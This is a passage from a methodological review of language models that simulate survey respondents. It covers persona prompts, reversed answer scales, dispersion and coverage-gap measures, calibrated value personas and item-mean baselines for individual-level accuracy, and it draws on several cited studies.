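| The same persona plus the country's name | 0.52 |
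| The country's name alone | 0.52 |
| Full persona without country or region | 0.34 |
| Full persona | 0.44 |
| Average of neighbouring countries' survey results | 0.55 |
| Region and national income per person | 0.62 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.98 |

Adding the country's name to the prompt produced nearly all of the improvement over the shortest persona. Further details brought no consistent gain, and political or socioeconomic details made the ranking worse. Wang concludes that the model associates each country's name with one general expectation, and that details about the respondent do not change it.

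The full persona without a country name reached 0.34, which complicates this conclusion because it shows that the details carry information about countries. Wang trained a simple classifier to guess the country from these personas, and it was right 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% for always guessing the same country. The wording of educational qualifications and marital status partly revealed the country. The details may add little to the country's name because they repeat some of the information it conveys.

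Wang also ran a placebo test, replacing the country in each full persona with a wrong one and changing nothing else. If the country name had no effect, a wrong name would not lower the correlation with the respondents' real countries. On the 29 questions whose scales run in the usual direction, the median correlation was 0.56 with the true name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong name. The median per-question drop from no name to a wrong name was 0.096, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.003 to 0.142).

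However, the false country name did not make the answers match the named country clearly better than the real one. When Wang scored the same answers against the named countries instead, the correlations were higher by a median of only 0.012, well within the margin of error. The respondents' other details apparently pulled the answers towards the real country about as strongly as the false name pulled them away. This is hard to explain if a model's expectations stay fixed whatever the respondent's details, though it does confirm that the name affects the answers.

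### Rankings that came out backwards

Qwen ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On trust in the police, it was +0.82. This contrast might seem to show that Qwen learned something badly wrong about European attitudes to homosexuality.

The answer scale was the main cause of the backward rankings. For 39 of the questions, the prompt gave only a range of digits, such as "1-5". On the question about gay men and lesbians, the survey uses 1 for strong agreement and 5 for strong disagreement. A model that takes 5 to mean strong agreement will give the most tolerant countries the highest numbers, which puts them last for tolerance. Ten of the 11 backward rankings came from the 13 questions with scales of this kind.

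Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions with and without the country's name and, separately, with and without words describing the two ends of the scale. With digits alone, adding the name improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on reversed ones. With words at both ends, adding the name improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on 8 of the 10 reversed ones in the main analysis. The gap between the two kinds of question almost disappeared. The pattern was the same for Llama. For the full persona, the median correlation over the 22 questions was 0.32 in a run with digits and 0.65 with words.

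Adding other details to a persona that already named the country never improved the results by nearly that much. The survey's human respondents see a card with labels, so the model was not answering the same question when the prompts used digits. This matters for measuring values because the European survey's PVQ-21 scale also runs in reverse. A researcher who supplies only the digits could get all ten value rankings backwards.

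Wang also suggests that the remaining errors may arise because the model reproduces what people say publicly about a country and misses what its residents report about themselves. The model reproduced differences between countries well for trust in institutions, a common subject of commentary, but reversed them for household income, health and safety after dark. However, those three questions also have reversed scales, so they are poor evidence for this explanation. Wang acknowledges that the design cannot separate knowledge of survey results from national stereotypes.

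Summary figures can hide all of these reversals. When Wang pooled the 1,260 combinations of country and question, the correlation was 0.82, but much of that comes from the questions' different scales. Human averages are higher on questions scored from 0 to 10 than on those scored from 1 to 4, so even a model that always chose the midpoint (5 or 2.5) would correlate with them.

### Levels, gaps and individuals

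The average of a country's neighbours ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did when given the country's name (0.55 against 0.52). This doesn't settle which method is better, because both figures include questions with unlabelled scales, which put the model at a disadvantage. The 0.65 with labels covers only 22 questions, so it isn't comparable with the neighbours' 0.55 either.

The neighbours were far more accurate than Qwen on levels. With the full persona, Qwen's typical error was 18.0% of the length of the scale, against 5.6% for the neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 10, that is 1.8 points against about 0.6. The neighbours were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. More than half of Qwen's error was a shift on each question that was the same for all countries. A researcher with some real data could subtract this shift, but the remaining error would still be roughly 6% to 8% of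 the scale, no better than the neighbours'.

Qwen also understated the differences between countries. The standard deviation of its country averages was 0.28 times the human one, so two countries that really differ by 2 points would differ by only about 0.6 points in Qwen's answers.

The generated answers barely matched individuals' own. Within a country, the median correlation between the two was at most 0.028 for any combination of model and prompt. Labels at the ends of the scale raised the correlation from 0.010 to 0.079 on the 22 questions. An ordinary regression on age, gender, education, income and political orientation reached 0.21, so the personas contained information that the model did not use. When Wang repeated a run, 95% of the variation between people in the same country proved to be random.

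Models did not predict individuals better in countries where they matched the human averages more closely. Across the 42 questions, Qwen's averages correlated with the human ones at 0.91 in Switzerland and 0.75 in Israel, but the mean correlation for individuals was lower in Switzerland (0.014) than in Israel (0.077).

Models of 7 or 8 billion parameters are small by current standards. Qwen3-235B, which other researchers used to simulate value circles, has about thirty times as many. Wang's two models tended to do well or badly on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.84, but we can't tell from two models of the same size how larger ones would perform. The figures for ranking countries probably apply least to larger models, because a larger model is likely to know more about each country and may guess the direction of an unlabelled scale from the question.

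The result for individuals is more likely to hold, because the facts in the persona partly limit how well any model can predict a person's answers. A correlation of 0.21 corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people. A better model might use the same facts more effectively than a regression does, but it cannot recover differences that those facts do not predict, unless the persona also describes the person's values. Wang cites a study of life satisfaction in 64 countries in which ordinary regression models beat four language models, which suggests that the problem with levels extends beyond these two models, at least for one question.

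### Whose answers a model resembles

Wightman and colleagues used the same round of the survey but did not give their ten commercial models any personas. Their alignment score rises as a model's answers get closer to a respondent's, and they measured each gap as a share of the number of answer options. To compare groups, they took each model's average score for a group, subtracted its average for the whole sample, and averaged these differences over the ten models.

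The resulting differences look tiny, so the last column converts them into points per question, as if every question had six options.

| Groups, with the better-matched one first | Difference in score | Points per question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.54 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.31 |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.23 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.06 |

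On average, the models' answers were about half a point further from Bulgarians' answers than from Swedes'. Scores rose with education and were higher for white-collar workers. More religious people had lower scores. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain this, since most models either support equal rights or refuse to answer.

A country's average could be low simply because more of its people belong to groups with low scores. The researchers therefore reweighted the respondents so that each country had roughly the same mix of education, religion and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

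They also measured how well country and social characteristics predicted a person's alignment score. Country alone explained from 7.3% of the variation for Mistral Large to 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. All 15 social characteristics together, including education, income, occupation and religion, explained about as much as country or less. Combined, country and social characteristics explained 27.8% to 42.8%, depending on the model. The researchers did not divide this combined share among the separate characteristics, so only the gaps between groups show how much each one matters.

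These percentages are larger than the 8% for values partly because they describe alignment scores. Each score averages over dozens of questions, which cancels much of the noise in a person's answers, and the questions include attitudes on which countries differ widely. When Wightman and colleagues used only the PVQ-21 portraits, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, and less than social characteristics did. For Claude Opus 4.6 alone, country still explained far more than social characteristics did.

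A group can also score well because its members avoid the ends of the scale. A model that tends to answer near the middle, as Mistral Large does, will be closer to these respondents whatever their values. The researchers calculated scores for an imaginary model that always chose the midpoint. These scores did not reproduce the main pattern, although a tendency to answer near the middle may affect the results for some groups.

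The study shows whose answers a model resembles when it isn't told whom to imitate. This helps in judging the views that may influence a chatbot's advice, but it doesn't show whether the model could imitate a group on request. If Swedes average 2 on a question, Bulgarians average 4, and the model answers 2 without a persona, it resembles the Swedes. The same model might still match the Bulgarian average exactly by answering 4 when the prompt describes a Bulgarian.

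### Steps for a group check

Researchers can use the steps below to test imitation with PVQ-21 and the European survey. These steps are in addition to the precautions on wording, repeats and missing answers that apply to any questionnaire study.

1. Choose groups with real answers to the same items, and count them before relying on a correlation. Across 30 countries, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. Across five levels of education, even 0.80 has an interval from about −0.28 to 0.99, so compare the averages directly.
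2. Remove any fact from the persona that answers the question. In an early version of Wang's study, the persona stated how many people the respondent could confide in, which was also one of the questions. The correlation for individuals was 0.85 with that fact and 0.04 without it.
3. Label the answer scale in words, and make sure that high numbers mean the same thing in both data sets before centring.
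4. Run the same personas with the true group label, with no label and with a false one, and run the label alone. Compare the false-label answers with both the real group and the named group. If the false label works as well as the true one, the match comes from something else in the prompt.
5. Calculate a baseline without a model. For a country, average its neighbours and leave the country itself out. For an occupation or a level of education, use the national average or the adjacent levels. Where no such data exist, generated answers would be most useful, but there is also no way to check them.
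6. Report every value separately, including those with negative correlations. Repeat the whole run to see how much the results change by chance. In Wang's study, the correlation for a typical question moved by 0.06 between identical runs.
7. Give the gaps between groups in scale points, next to the human ones. If pensioners and students differ by 0.5 points on tradition and their simulated counterparts differ by 2, the order is right but the gap is four times too large. The error can go in either direction: Wang's models shrank the gaps between countries, while personas answering PVQ-40 have exaggerated differences between social groups.

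## Checking the spread and the combinations of answers

A model that gives the right average for every group may still make the people in each group too much alike. To test for this, researchers first compare how much the generated and human answers to each question vary. They then check whether the generated respondents combine their answers as real people do.

### Measuring spread

The dispersion ratio is the standard deviation of the generated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means the two sets of answers vary equally, and a ratio of 0.5 means the generated answers vary half as much. The invented samples below all average 3.5 on a six-point question.

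| Share giving each answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Standard deviation | Dispersion ratio | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 1.5 | | |
| Narrow model | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.8 |
| Split model | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.6 |

The narrow model gives only the two middle answers, which explains its low ratio. The split model has a perfect ratio, although it describes a society of two opposed camps with nobody in between. The Wasserstein distance in the last column detects both errors. For a single question, it is the average number of points that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It equals the sum of the absolute differences between the two samples in the share of answers at or below each option. For the narrow model, these differences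 are 0.1, 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, which add up to 0.8. The distance also grows when the averages differ, so researchers should report it together with the dispersion ratio and the difference in averages.

### Variety that comes from chance

Generated answers vary because the personas differ and because the software draws each answer at random. Suppose the personas' average answers to a question have a standard deviation of 0.3, while repeated answers from any one persona have a standard deviation of 1.47. The variances add up to 0.09 + 2.16 = 2.25, so the whole sample has a standard deviation of 1.5, the same as the people in the table. Yet only 4% of the variance comes from differences between personas, and the rest comes from the random draws.

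A researcher can't detect this chance variation from a single run, but with two runs can correlate each persona's first answer with its second. In this example the correlation would be about 0.04. The target is the human test–retest correlation. In Wang's European study, nearly all the variation within countries was due to chance.

Chance variety also shrinks when researchers average items into value scores. If a model's answers to four items each have a standard deviation of 1.5 and vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.75. If people's answers have the same spread on each item but correlate at 0.3, their average has a standard deviation of 1.03. A model can therefore have a dispersion ratio of 1 on every item but only 0.73 on the value score, so researchers need to check both.

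### Two thousand simulated Singaporeans

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, measured the spread of answers from a recent model, GPT-5.4. They wrote personas for the 2,012 people in Singapore's sample of the World Values Survey, using 14 facts about each person, such as age, religion, ethnicity and education. The model answered 27 questions, none of them a PVQ portrait. Eight were about the effects of immigration, and 19 were about whether acts such as theft, divorce or euthanasia can be justified.

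The researchers compared two ways of asking the questions. In "slow" sampling, they sent the questions in small blocks and started afresh after each block, while in "fast" sampling they sent them all in one prompt. They ran each persona 30 times in each mode at a temperature of 1, which produced 60,360 simulated respondents per mode.

The simulated Singaporeans' answers varied less than those of real Singaporeans on every question. Their standard deviation averaged 24% of the human one with slow sampling and 23% with fast sampling. The published standard deviations appear to pool all 30 runs, so these figures would already include chance variation between runs. The average answers matched much better, typically falling within 0.4 human standard deviations of the human average.

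GPT-5.4 gave the same answer every time on eight questions. It always agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better life, and it always gave the lowest rating, 1 ("never justifiable"), to benefits fraud, theft, bribery, wife-beating, terrorism, political violence and violence against other people. The errors on these questions differ in size, even though the dispersion ratio is zero for all eight. When a model always answers 1, the Wasserstein distance is the human average minus 1. For theft this is 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, because nearly all Singaporeans also condemn it. For benefits fraud it is 1.51 points, so the model failed to reproduce a real difference of opinion. Without the eight questions, the average dispersion ratio rises to about a third, which is still low.

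Homosexuality was the exception, with a standard deviation 70% as large as the human one in slow sampling and 66% in fast sampling. (The paper calls these figures shares of the variance, but those shares are 48% and 43%.) Lam and colleagues suggest that the model recognises homosexuality as the one moral question on which Singapore is openly divided. Facts in the persona, such as religion and age, may also predict this opinion better than they predict the others. The wider spread did not make the average accurate. The model's average in slow sampling was 5.05 on the ten-point scale, against 3.38 for people.

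Fast sampling cost half as much as slow sampling and took about a seventh of the time, without making the spread noticeably worse. A researcher who sends a whole questionnaire in one prompt to save money therefore probably loses little spread, at least with this model.

### Personas that barely change the answers

Earlier models had a similar problem with values. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the PVQ-RR and a questionnaire about moral principles. Each model answered as 200 random personas. On average about 60% of the answers fell on a single option, and in some cases more than 95% did. The models' results for this set of personas and two other random sets correlated at about 0.99 or higher.

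Lee and colleagues call this resistance to personas "inertia" and treat the correlation as evidence that it comes from the models. The evidence is weak, because real people would produce the same result. People differ substantially in the invented population used earlier to judge correlations between averages, but the average profiles of two separate samples of 200 would still correlate at 0.99. The 60% figure is also hard to judge without a human sample, since people favour some answers too.

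The personas were also odd, because the researchers drew each attribute separately and gave every option an equal chance. One example is a 33-year-old farm owner, born in Macao and living in Italy, who has the highest possible income and no schooling beyond early childhood. Models may give a default answer when a description doesn't match a familiar kind of person.

The better evidence comes from how much each attribute changed the answers, which the researchers measured for three models. Personas without a religion averaged 2.48 on tradition, while Orthodox Christian personas averaged 4.32. Religion had an effect of 1.42 standard deviations on tradition but only 0.32 on universalism, and a persona's sex made almost no difference to any value. Answers to the moral questionnaire also varied more on some topics than others. About 90% of the answers on harm and fairness fell on two neighbouring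 options, compared with 62% to 68% for loyalty, authority and purity. The models therefore responded to personas, but mainly where the description suggested a familiar stereotype.

GPT-5.4 showed much the same pattern in Singapore, where its answers varied widely on homosexuality and not at all on violence. The problem has therefore not gone away, but the two studies asked different questions, so they cannot show whether newer models have improved.

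### Why matching each question is not enough

Even if a researcher corrects the spread until every question has exactly the human distribution, the simulated respondents may still combine answers in ways that no real person does. For example, suppose people answer three yes-or-no questions in only four ways: no to all three, or yes to exactly two. If the four patterns are equally common, half the people say yes to each question, and the answers to any two questions are uncorrelated.

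Now suppose a program answers each of the three questions by tossing a coin. Like the real people, it says yes half the time, and its answers are uncorrelated. But half of its simulated respondents say yes to exactly one question or to all three, which none of the real people do. The researcher can find this error only by comparing respondents' full sets of answers, because the distributions and the correlations match.

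Kumagae and Kaneko propose a way to do this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. They treat each respondent's full set of answers as a point. The distance between two respondents is their average disagreement per question, as a share of the answer scale. For questions whose options have no natural order, any disagreement counts as 1. The calculation then has three steps:

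1. For each human respondent, find the distance to the nearest generated respondent, and take the 95th percentile of these distances. This focuses on the people whom the model represents worst, without depending on the single worst case.
2. Do the same from each human respondent to the nearest other human respondent.
3. Divide the first figure by the second. The result is the respondent coverage gap.

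A gap of 1 means the generated respondents are as close to the human ones as another human sample would be. The off-support ratio measures in the other direction, from each generated respondent to the nearest human one, and uses the same divisor. A ratio above 1 means some generated respondents are unlike anyone in the human sample.

In a very small sample, the largest distance can replace the 95th percentile. Suppose six people score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on one value, so each is 1 point from the nearest other person. If every generated respondent scores 3 or 4, the people at 1 and 6 are 2 points from the nearest generated respondent. The coverage gap is 2, but the off-support ratio is 0 because every generated respondent exactly matches someone. Kumagae and Kaneko use the term "contraction" for this pattern, in which the model produces plausible, typical people and leaves out the rest.

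### Six models and a statistical baseline

They applied the method to 2,594 Americans in the World Values Survey and 5,453 in the 2024 American National Election Studies, using 100 questions from each survey. They formed groups of people who shared up to eight traits, such as sex, age and income, and had each model generate 100 respondents for every group. For each simulated respondent, they gave the model the group's traits and up to three of that respondent's earlier answers.

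The comparison also included respondents generated by two simple statistical methods that use no language model. The first draws each answer independently from the group's real distribution for that question. The second, a Gaussian copula, uses the same distributions and also reproduces the correlations between answers to each pair of questions.

| | Coverage gap, values survey | Off-support ratio, values survey | Coverage gap, election study | Off-support ratio, election study |
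|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.27 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

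All six models covered the human respondents less well than independent draws, a method that ignores every connection between answers. The respondents that Gemini, Gemma and Llama simulated clustered too closely around typical people. The other three models produced some respondents unlike any real American in the election study.

The comparison favours the statistical methods, because the researchers fitted them to the same people whose answers they were meant to cover. When the researchers fitted the methods to other people from the same groups, the copula's gap on the values survey rose from 1.05 to 1.09, compared with 1.19 to 1.26 for the models. The models still did worse, though Llama nearly tied with independent draws in the election study. Both statistical methods need real answers to the same questions, so they can't replace a model when nobody has run the survey, but they show how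 much information about people the models lack.

The choice of the 95th percentile also matters. At the median, which describes how well a model covers an ordinary respondent, Gemini, Gemma and Llama all beat independent draws on the values survey. They cover unusual people less well. That might be acceptable in a study of typical opinion, but not in a study of minorities or of people with rare combinations of values.

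### What narrowed the gap

Kumagae and Kaneko then changed the settings on a smaller selection of groups, where independent draws had gaps of 1.16 and 1.27.

Showing the model all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers, instead of at most three, helped every model on both surveys. Gemma's gap fell to 1.11 on the values survey and Llama's to 1.16 on the election study, both clearly better than independent draws. Having GPT-5.4 nano reason more before each answer lowered its gap on the election study from 1.39 to 1.25.

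Larger models gave mixed results. The full GPT-5.4 did better than the nano version on both surveys, with gaps of 1.20 and 1.26. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Flash-Lite on the election study (1.25) but slightly worse on the values survey (1.24). Both larger models contracted more than the smaller ones, with off-support ratios of 0.69 on the values survey. They seem to be better at producing convincing Americans, but not a full range of them. No model matched the copula in any setting.

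Varying the temperature between 0.1 and 1.5 changed the gap by no more than 0.03 for any model. Higher temperatures raised some off-support ratios, most of all Qwen's, which rose from 0.81 to 1.09 on the values survey. The extra randomness produced less realistic respondents without covering more of the real ones. Generating more respondents narrowed the gap slowly. With 10,000 per group, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the values survey, while the gap for independent draws fell to 1.00.

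The researchers also adjusted the generated answers until each question had the human distribution. On the values survey, this lowered the models' gaps to between 1.13 and 1.15, just below the 1.16 for independent draws. Since the distributions were now equal, the models' combinations of answers accounted for the remaining difference of 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the correlations in the copula. This comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the adjustment changes some answers at random and may break up realistic combinations. Even so, the generated answers lacked most of the relationships found among a real respondent's answers.

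Kumagae and Kaneko tested only American samples. They did not try detailed backstories or models trained further on survey answers, either of which might do better.

### Five clusters of human values

A coarser test is to sort people into clusters with similar value profiles, assign each generated respondent to the nearest cluster, and compare the share of people in each cluster with the share of generated respondents. *Do LLMs Have Values?* provides one set of clusters, based on the same converted survey scores it used to compare models with countries.

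| Cluster | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% |

Nine of the 12 large commercial models in the study, including GPT-5, came closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest human type. The study concludes that models have settled into a narrow set of values at the edge of the human range, and that each model's answers vary less than those of any country's population.

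Neither conclusion is well supported. A model's spread in this study comes from changes in the prompt, whereas the human spread comes from differences between people, so the two figures measure different things. The study's count also contradicts the general claim, since only 11 of 21 models varied less than the least varied country. The clusters are hard to interpret because the text describes Curious Idealists as high in stimulation and self-direction, but the results table lists power, universalism and conformity as their top values. This mismatch and the doubts about the conversion to Schwartz scores make the placement of individual models unreliable.

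The cluster test is still useful if researchers apply it to personas and use human answers to a Schwartz questionnaire. Suppose one type makes up 37% of people but 80% of personas, and another makes up 10% of people but 1% of personas. Researchers can then see which kinds of people are underrepresented, which a single coverage figure cannot show.

### Personas built from measured values

When a model lacks information about how people's values vary, researchers can supply it. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) built personas from real participants' answers to ten World Values Survey items on subjects such as religion, authority and social norms. A language model turned each answer into a sentence beginning with "You", and the ten sentences together made a persona. The best instructions for writing the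 sentences told the language model not to infer wider views from an answer, so that a sentence about opposing homosexuality, for example, would not suggest conservative views on everything.

Twelve models then answered 35 other questions from the same survey for ten countries. The researchers averaged each model's answer probabilities over the personas and compared the resulting country averages with the human ones. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the answer scale.

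| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical human | 16.4% | 12.4% | 21.0% |
| The country's name | 15.4% | 11.7% | 17.4% |
| Demographic persona | 13.8% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| Value persona | 10.8% | 8.6% | 12.1% |

Value personas had the lowest average error in all ten countries, and descriptions in sentences worked much better than a plain list of the participant's answers. Some of the test questions, though, are close to the information in the personas. A persona that describes someone's attitude to religion makes it easier to guess how important religion is in their life. The method also needs survey answers from the target country, so researchers still have to find respondents, even if they may not need to ask them new questions. Abels and colleagues compared the method only with other prompts, not with a simple estimate such as the average of a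 country's neighbours. In Wang's study, that average was off by just 5.6% of the scale, though for different countries and questions.

The value personas increased the variety of answers, but it remained well below the human level. The researchers therefore widened the distributions afterwards. Raising the temperature alone would widen them but also shift the average towards the middle of the scale. For example, if a model gives the answers 1 to 6 probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.07, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.10, the average is 4.66 and the standard deviation is 0.90. A temperature of 2 raises the standard deviation to 1.33 but lowers the average to 4.27.

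To prevent this shift, they multiply each probability by a second factor:

new probability of answer r ∝ p(r)^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Here p(r) is the original probability, T is the temperature, and β is the number that restores the original average. In the example, β is about 0.25, which brings the average back to 4.66 and leaves a standard deviation of 1.15. To test the method fairly, the researchers chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions. The spread of the generated answers then came much closer to the human spread, and the errors in the averages stayed the same by design.

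### What widening cannot fix

The correction leaves each persona's average answer unchanged, so the spread it adds is random and cannot make the personas differ more from one another. Suppose three people answer 2, 4 and 6 on tradition, and a model's averages for their personas are 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. After widening, the model will sometimes answer 2 and sometimes 6, but it will give either answer almost as often for one persona as for another. The overall distribution may look right even though the answers are almost no help in telling who holds which view.

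No test of the overall distribution can detect this, because shuffling the answers among the personas leaves the distribution unchanged. Widening the spread of answers doesn't repair the combinations. If the software draws each answer separately, more randomness weakens the links between a respondent's answers. Kumagae and Kaneko's adjustment used the true human distribution for every question, and it still left the models well short of the copula.

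Widening is therefore reasonable for someone who needs only the distribution of answers to one question, for example to estimate how many people hold an extreme view. Abels and colleagues say that better predictions for a population do not imply accurate predictions for individuals. Their design would allow a direct test of accuracy for individuals, since each persona comes from a real participant who also answered the survey's other questions.

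## Testing whether a model reproduces particular people

To test a model on individuals, a researcher divides each participant's answers into two parts, puts one part into the persona, and has the model predict the other. The researcher then compares each prediction with that participant's own answer. The persona must not contain the withheld answers or near-copies of the withheld questions. It also helps to ask participants the same questions again a few weeks later, because people don't repeat their answers exactly and no model can predict random changes.

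### Why accuracy rewards the average answer

The usual score for one prediction is

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| / (highest option − lowest option),

averaged over people and questions. On a six-point scale, an error of one point costs 0.2. Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, calls this the measure of individual-level fidelity on which the field has settled. Researchers also correlate predictions with answers, pooling all people and questions.

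Both scores can favour a prediction that uses no information about the individual. In the example below, three invented people answer one benevolence portrait and then one power portrait. The item-mean baseline predicts the average answer to each portrait for everyone. The personal model ranks the three people correctly on both portraits, but its predictions are one point too low on benevolence and one point too high on power.

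| | Own answers | Item-mean baseline | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6, 1 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Eli | 5, 2 | 5, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Fay | 4, 3 | 5, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *Accuracy* | | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| *Pooled correlation* | | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The baseline does better on both scores, although it predicts the same answers for Dana and Fay. Most of the variation in the table is between the two questions, and the baseline captures all of that difference. Correlating one person's predicted and actual answers across questions has the same weakness, because an average value profile resembles nearly everyone's.

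To remove this advantage, the researcher subtracts each question's average human answer from both the answers and the predictions. This leaves each person's deviations from the average, which are +1 and −1 for Dana, 0 and 0 for Eli, and −1 and +1 for Fay. The baseline's predicted deviations are all zero. The personal model's are 0 and 0 for Dana, −1 and +1 for Eli, and −2 and +2 for Fay, and they correlate with the true deviations at 0.63. The square of this correlation, 0.40, is the de-meaned R², the share of the variation in deviations that the predictions explain. If the researcher instead subtracts the model's own averages from its predictions, this removes the model's errors in the average answer to each question, and the score rises to 1. Researchers should also report the unsquared correlation, because a model that predicted every deviation with the wrong sign could score 1 as well.

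A second check is to reassign the predictions, so that Dana's go to Eli, Eli's to Fay and Fay's to Dana. The baseline's accuracy stays the same, because it makes the same predictions for everyone. If a model's predictions contain information specific to each person, its de-meaned score should fall.

### Four datasets

Ahn, Mao and Lee ran both checks in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They had reviewed 52 empirical papers that use models in place of human respondents, and found only six that compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six included the item-mean baseline.

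Their main dataset, which they call the Megastudy, comes from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), by Tianyi Peng and colleagues. Each persona contains hundreds of survey questions with one participant's answers, and the models predict that person's answers in new studies. The second dataset, Twin-2K-500, supplied those survey answers and also has its own withheld questions. The third is the American National Election Studies, with GPT-3's predictions from *Out of One, Many*. The last, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. Other researchers had trained its model, Socrates, a version of Qwen2.5-14B, on 170 of the experiments, which left 40 for testing.

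| Dataset | Model | Model's accuracy | Baseline's accuracy | Variation in deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| Election study | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Socrates | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracies are on a scale from 0 to 100, and their exact definitions differ between datasets, so they can be compared only within a row. The baseline was more accurate than the model in every row. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's average answers to 133 questions correlated with the human averages at 0.774, but its predictions explained only 4.4% of the differences between people. Subtracting the model's own averages raised this to 5.7%, so little of the shortfall comes from its answers being too high or too low on average.

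The 4.4% is small, but chance doesn't explain it. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions among participants 10,000 times, the score never rose above 0.036%. GPT-4.1 therefore used the personas to tell people apart, but not very effectively.

Like the statistical methods that Kumagae and Kaneko used, the baseline needs other people's answers to the same question, so it can't replace a model on a question nobody has asked before. But because the baseline won, an accuracy of 75 is not evidence of knowledge about individuals.

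### How much is there to predict?

A model would also score badly if people's deviations were mostly random. Ahn and colleagues checked this with Twin-2K-500, whose participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They used 49 of these questions to separate the part of each deviation that persisted from the part that changed. The persistent part made up 61.2% of the variation, which is the most that any predictor could explain. A person's own earlier answer explains less, about 37% (0.612 squared), because that answer also contains random variation. GPT-4.1-mini's 5.3% is far below both.

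They then divided the persistent part in two. The person signal is someone's general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people on most questions. The person-by-item signal is whatever is specific to one person and one question, such as a stronger liking for jazz than the person's other answers would suggest.

| Part of the variation in deviations | Share | Recovered by the person's earlier answers | Recovered by the model |
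|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Random variation | 38.8% | | |

Centring a value profile removes something like the person signal. The remaining differences, such as Mira's preference for benevolence over power, belong to the person-by-item signal. If the same pattern held for the PVQ, a model would reproduce least accurately the differences that centred scores are meant to show. But these 49 questions were not about Schwartz's values, and the result depended heavily on the topic.

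On ten questions about support for public policies, including deportation, the person-by-item signal made up 55.7% of the variation, and the model recovered 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 questions outside the policy task, the signal was nearly as large, at 49.7%, but the model recovered only 0.4 points. A plausible explanation is that knowing someone's party, religion and income helps much more in predicting their view of deportation than their reaction to a puzzle about lotteries. But Ahn and colleagues point out that their comparison can't show whether the personas lack the relevant information or the model fails to use it.

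### Richer personas and further training

More detail about a person improves the predictions. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.1% of the variation in deviations with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record of earlier answers. No other model or prompt in that dataset exceeded 4.4%. GPT-5, DeepSeek and two Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, explained 2.2% to 3.4%.

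To test how well the records could predict answers, Ahn and colleagues also tried ridge regression, a form of ordinary regression that keeps its coefficients small so that it can handle hundreds of facts at once. For each question, they fitted it to some participants' records and answers, then used it to predict the answers of others. It explained 9.0% of the variation in the Megastudy and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the language models. The comparison is unequal, since the regression was given other people's answers to the question and the models weren't. Still, as in Wang's European study, the models left some of the personas' information unused. Even the regression explained only a quarter of the 61.2% that persists, so much of what makes people differ on these questions may not be in the records in any simple form.

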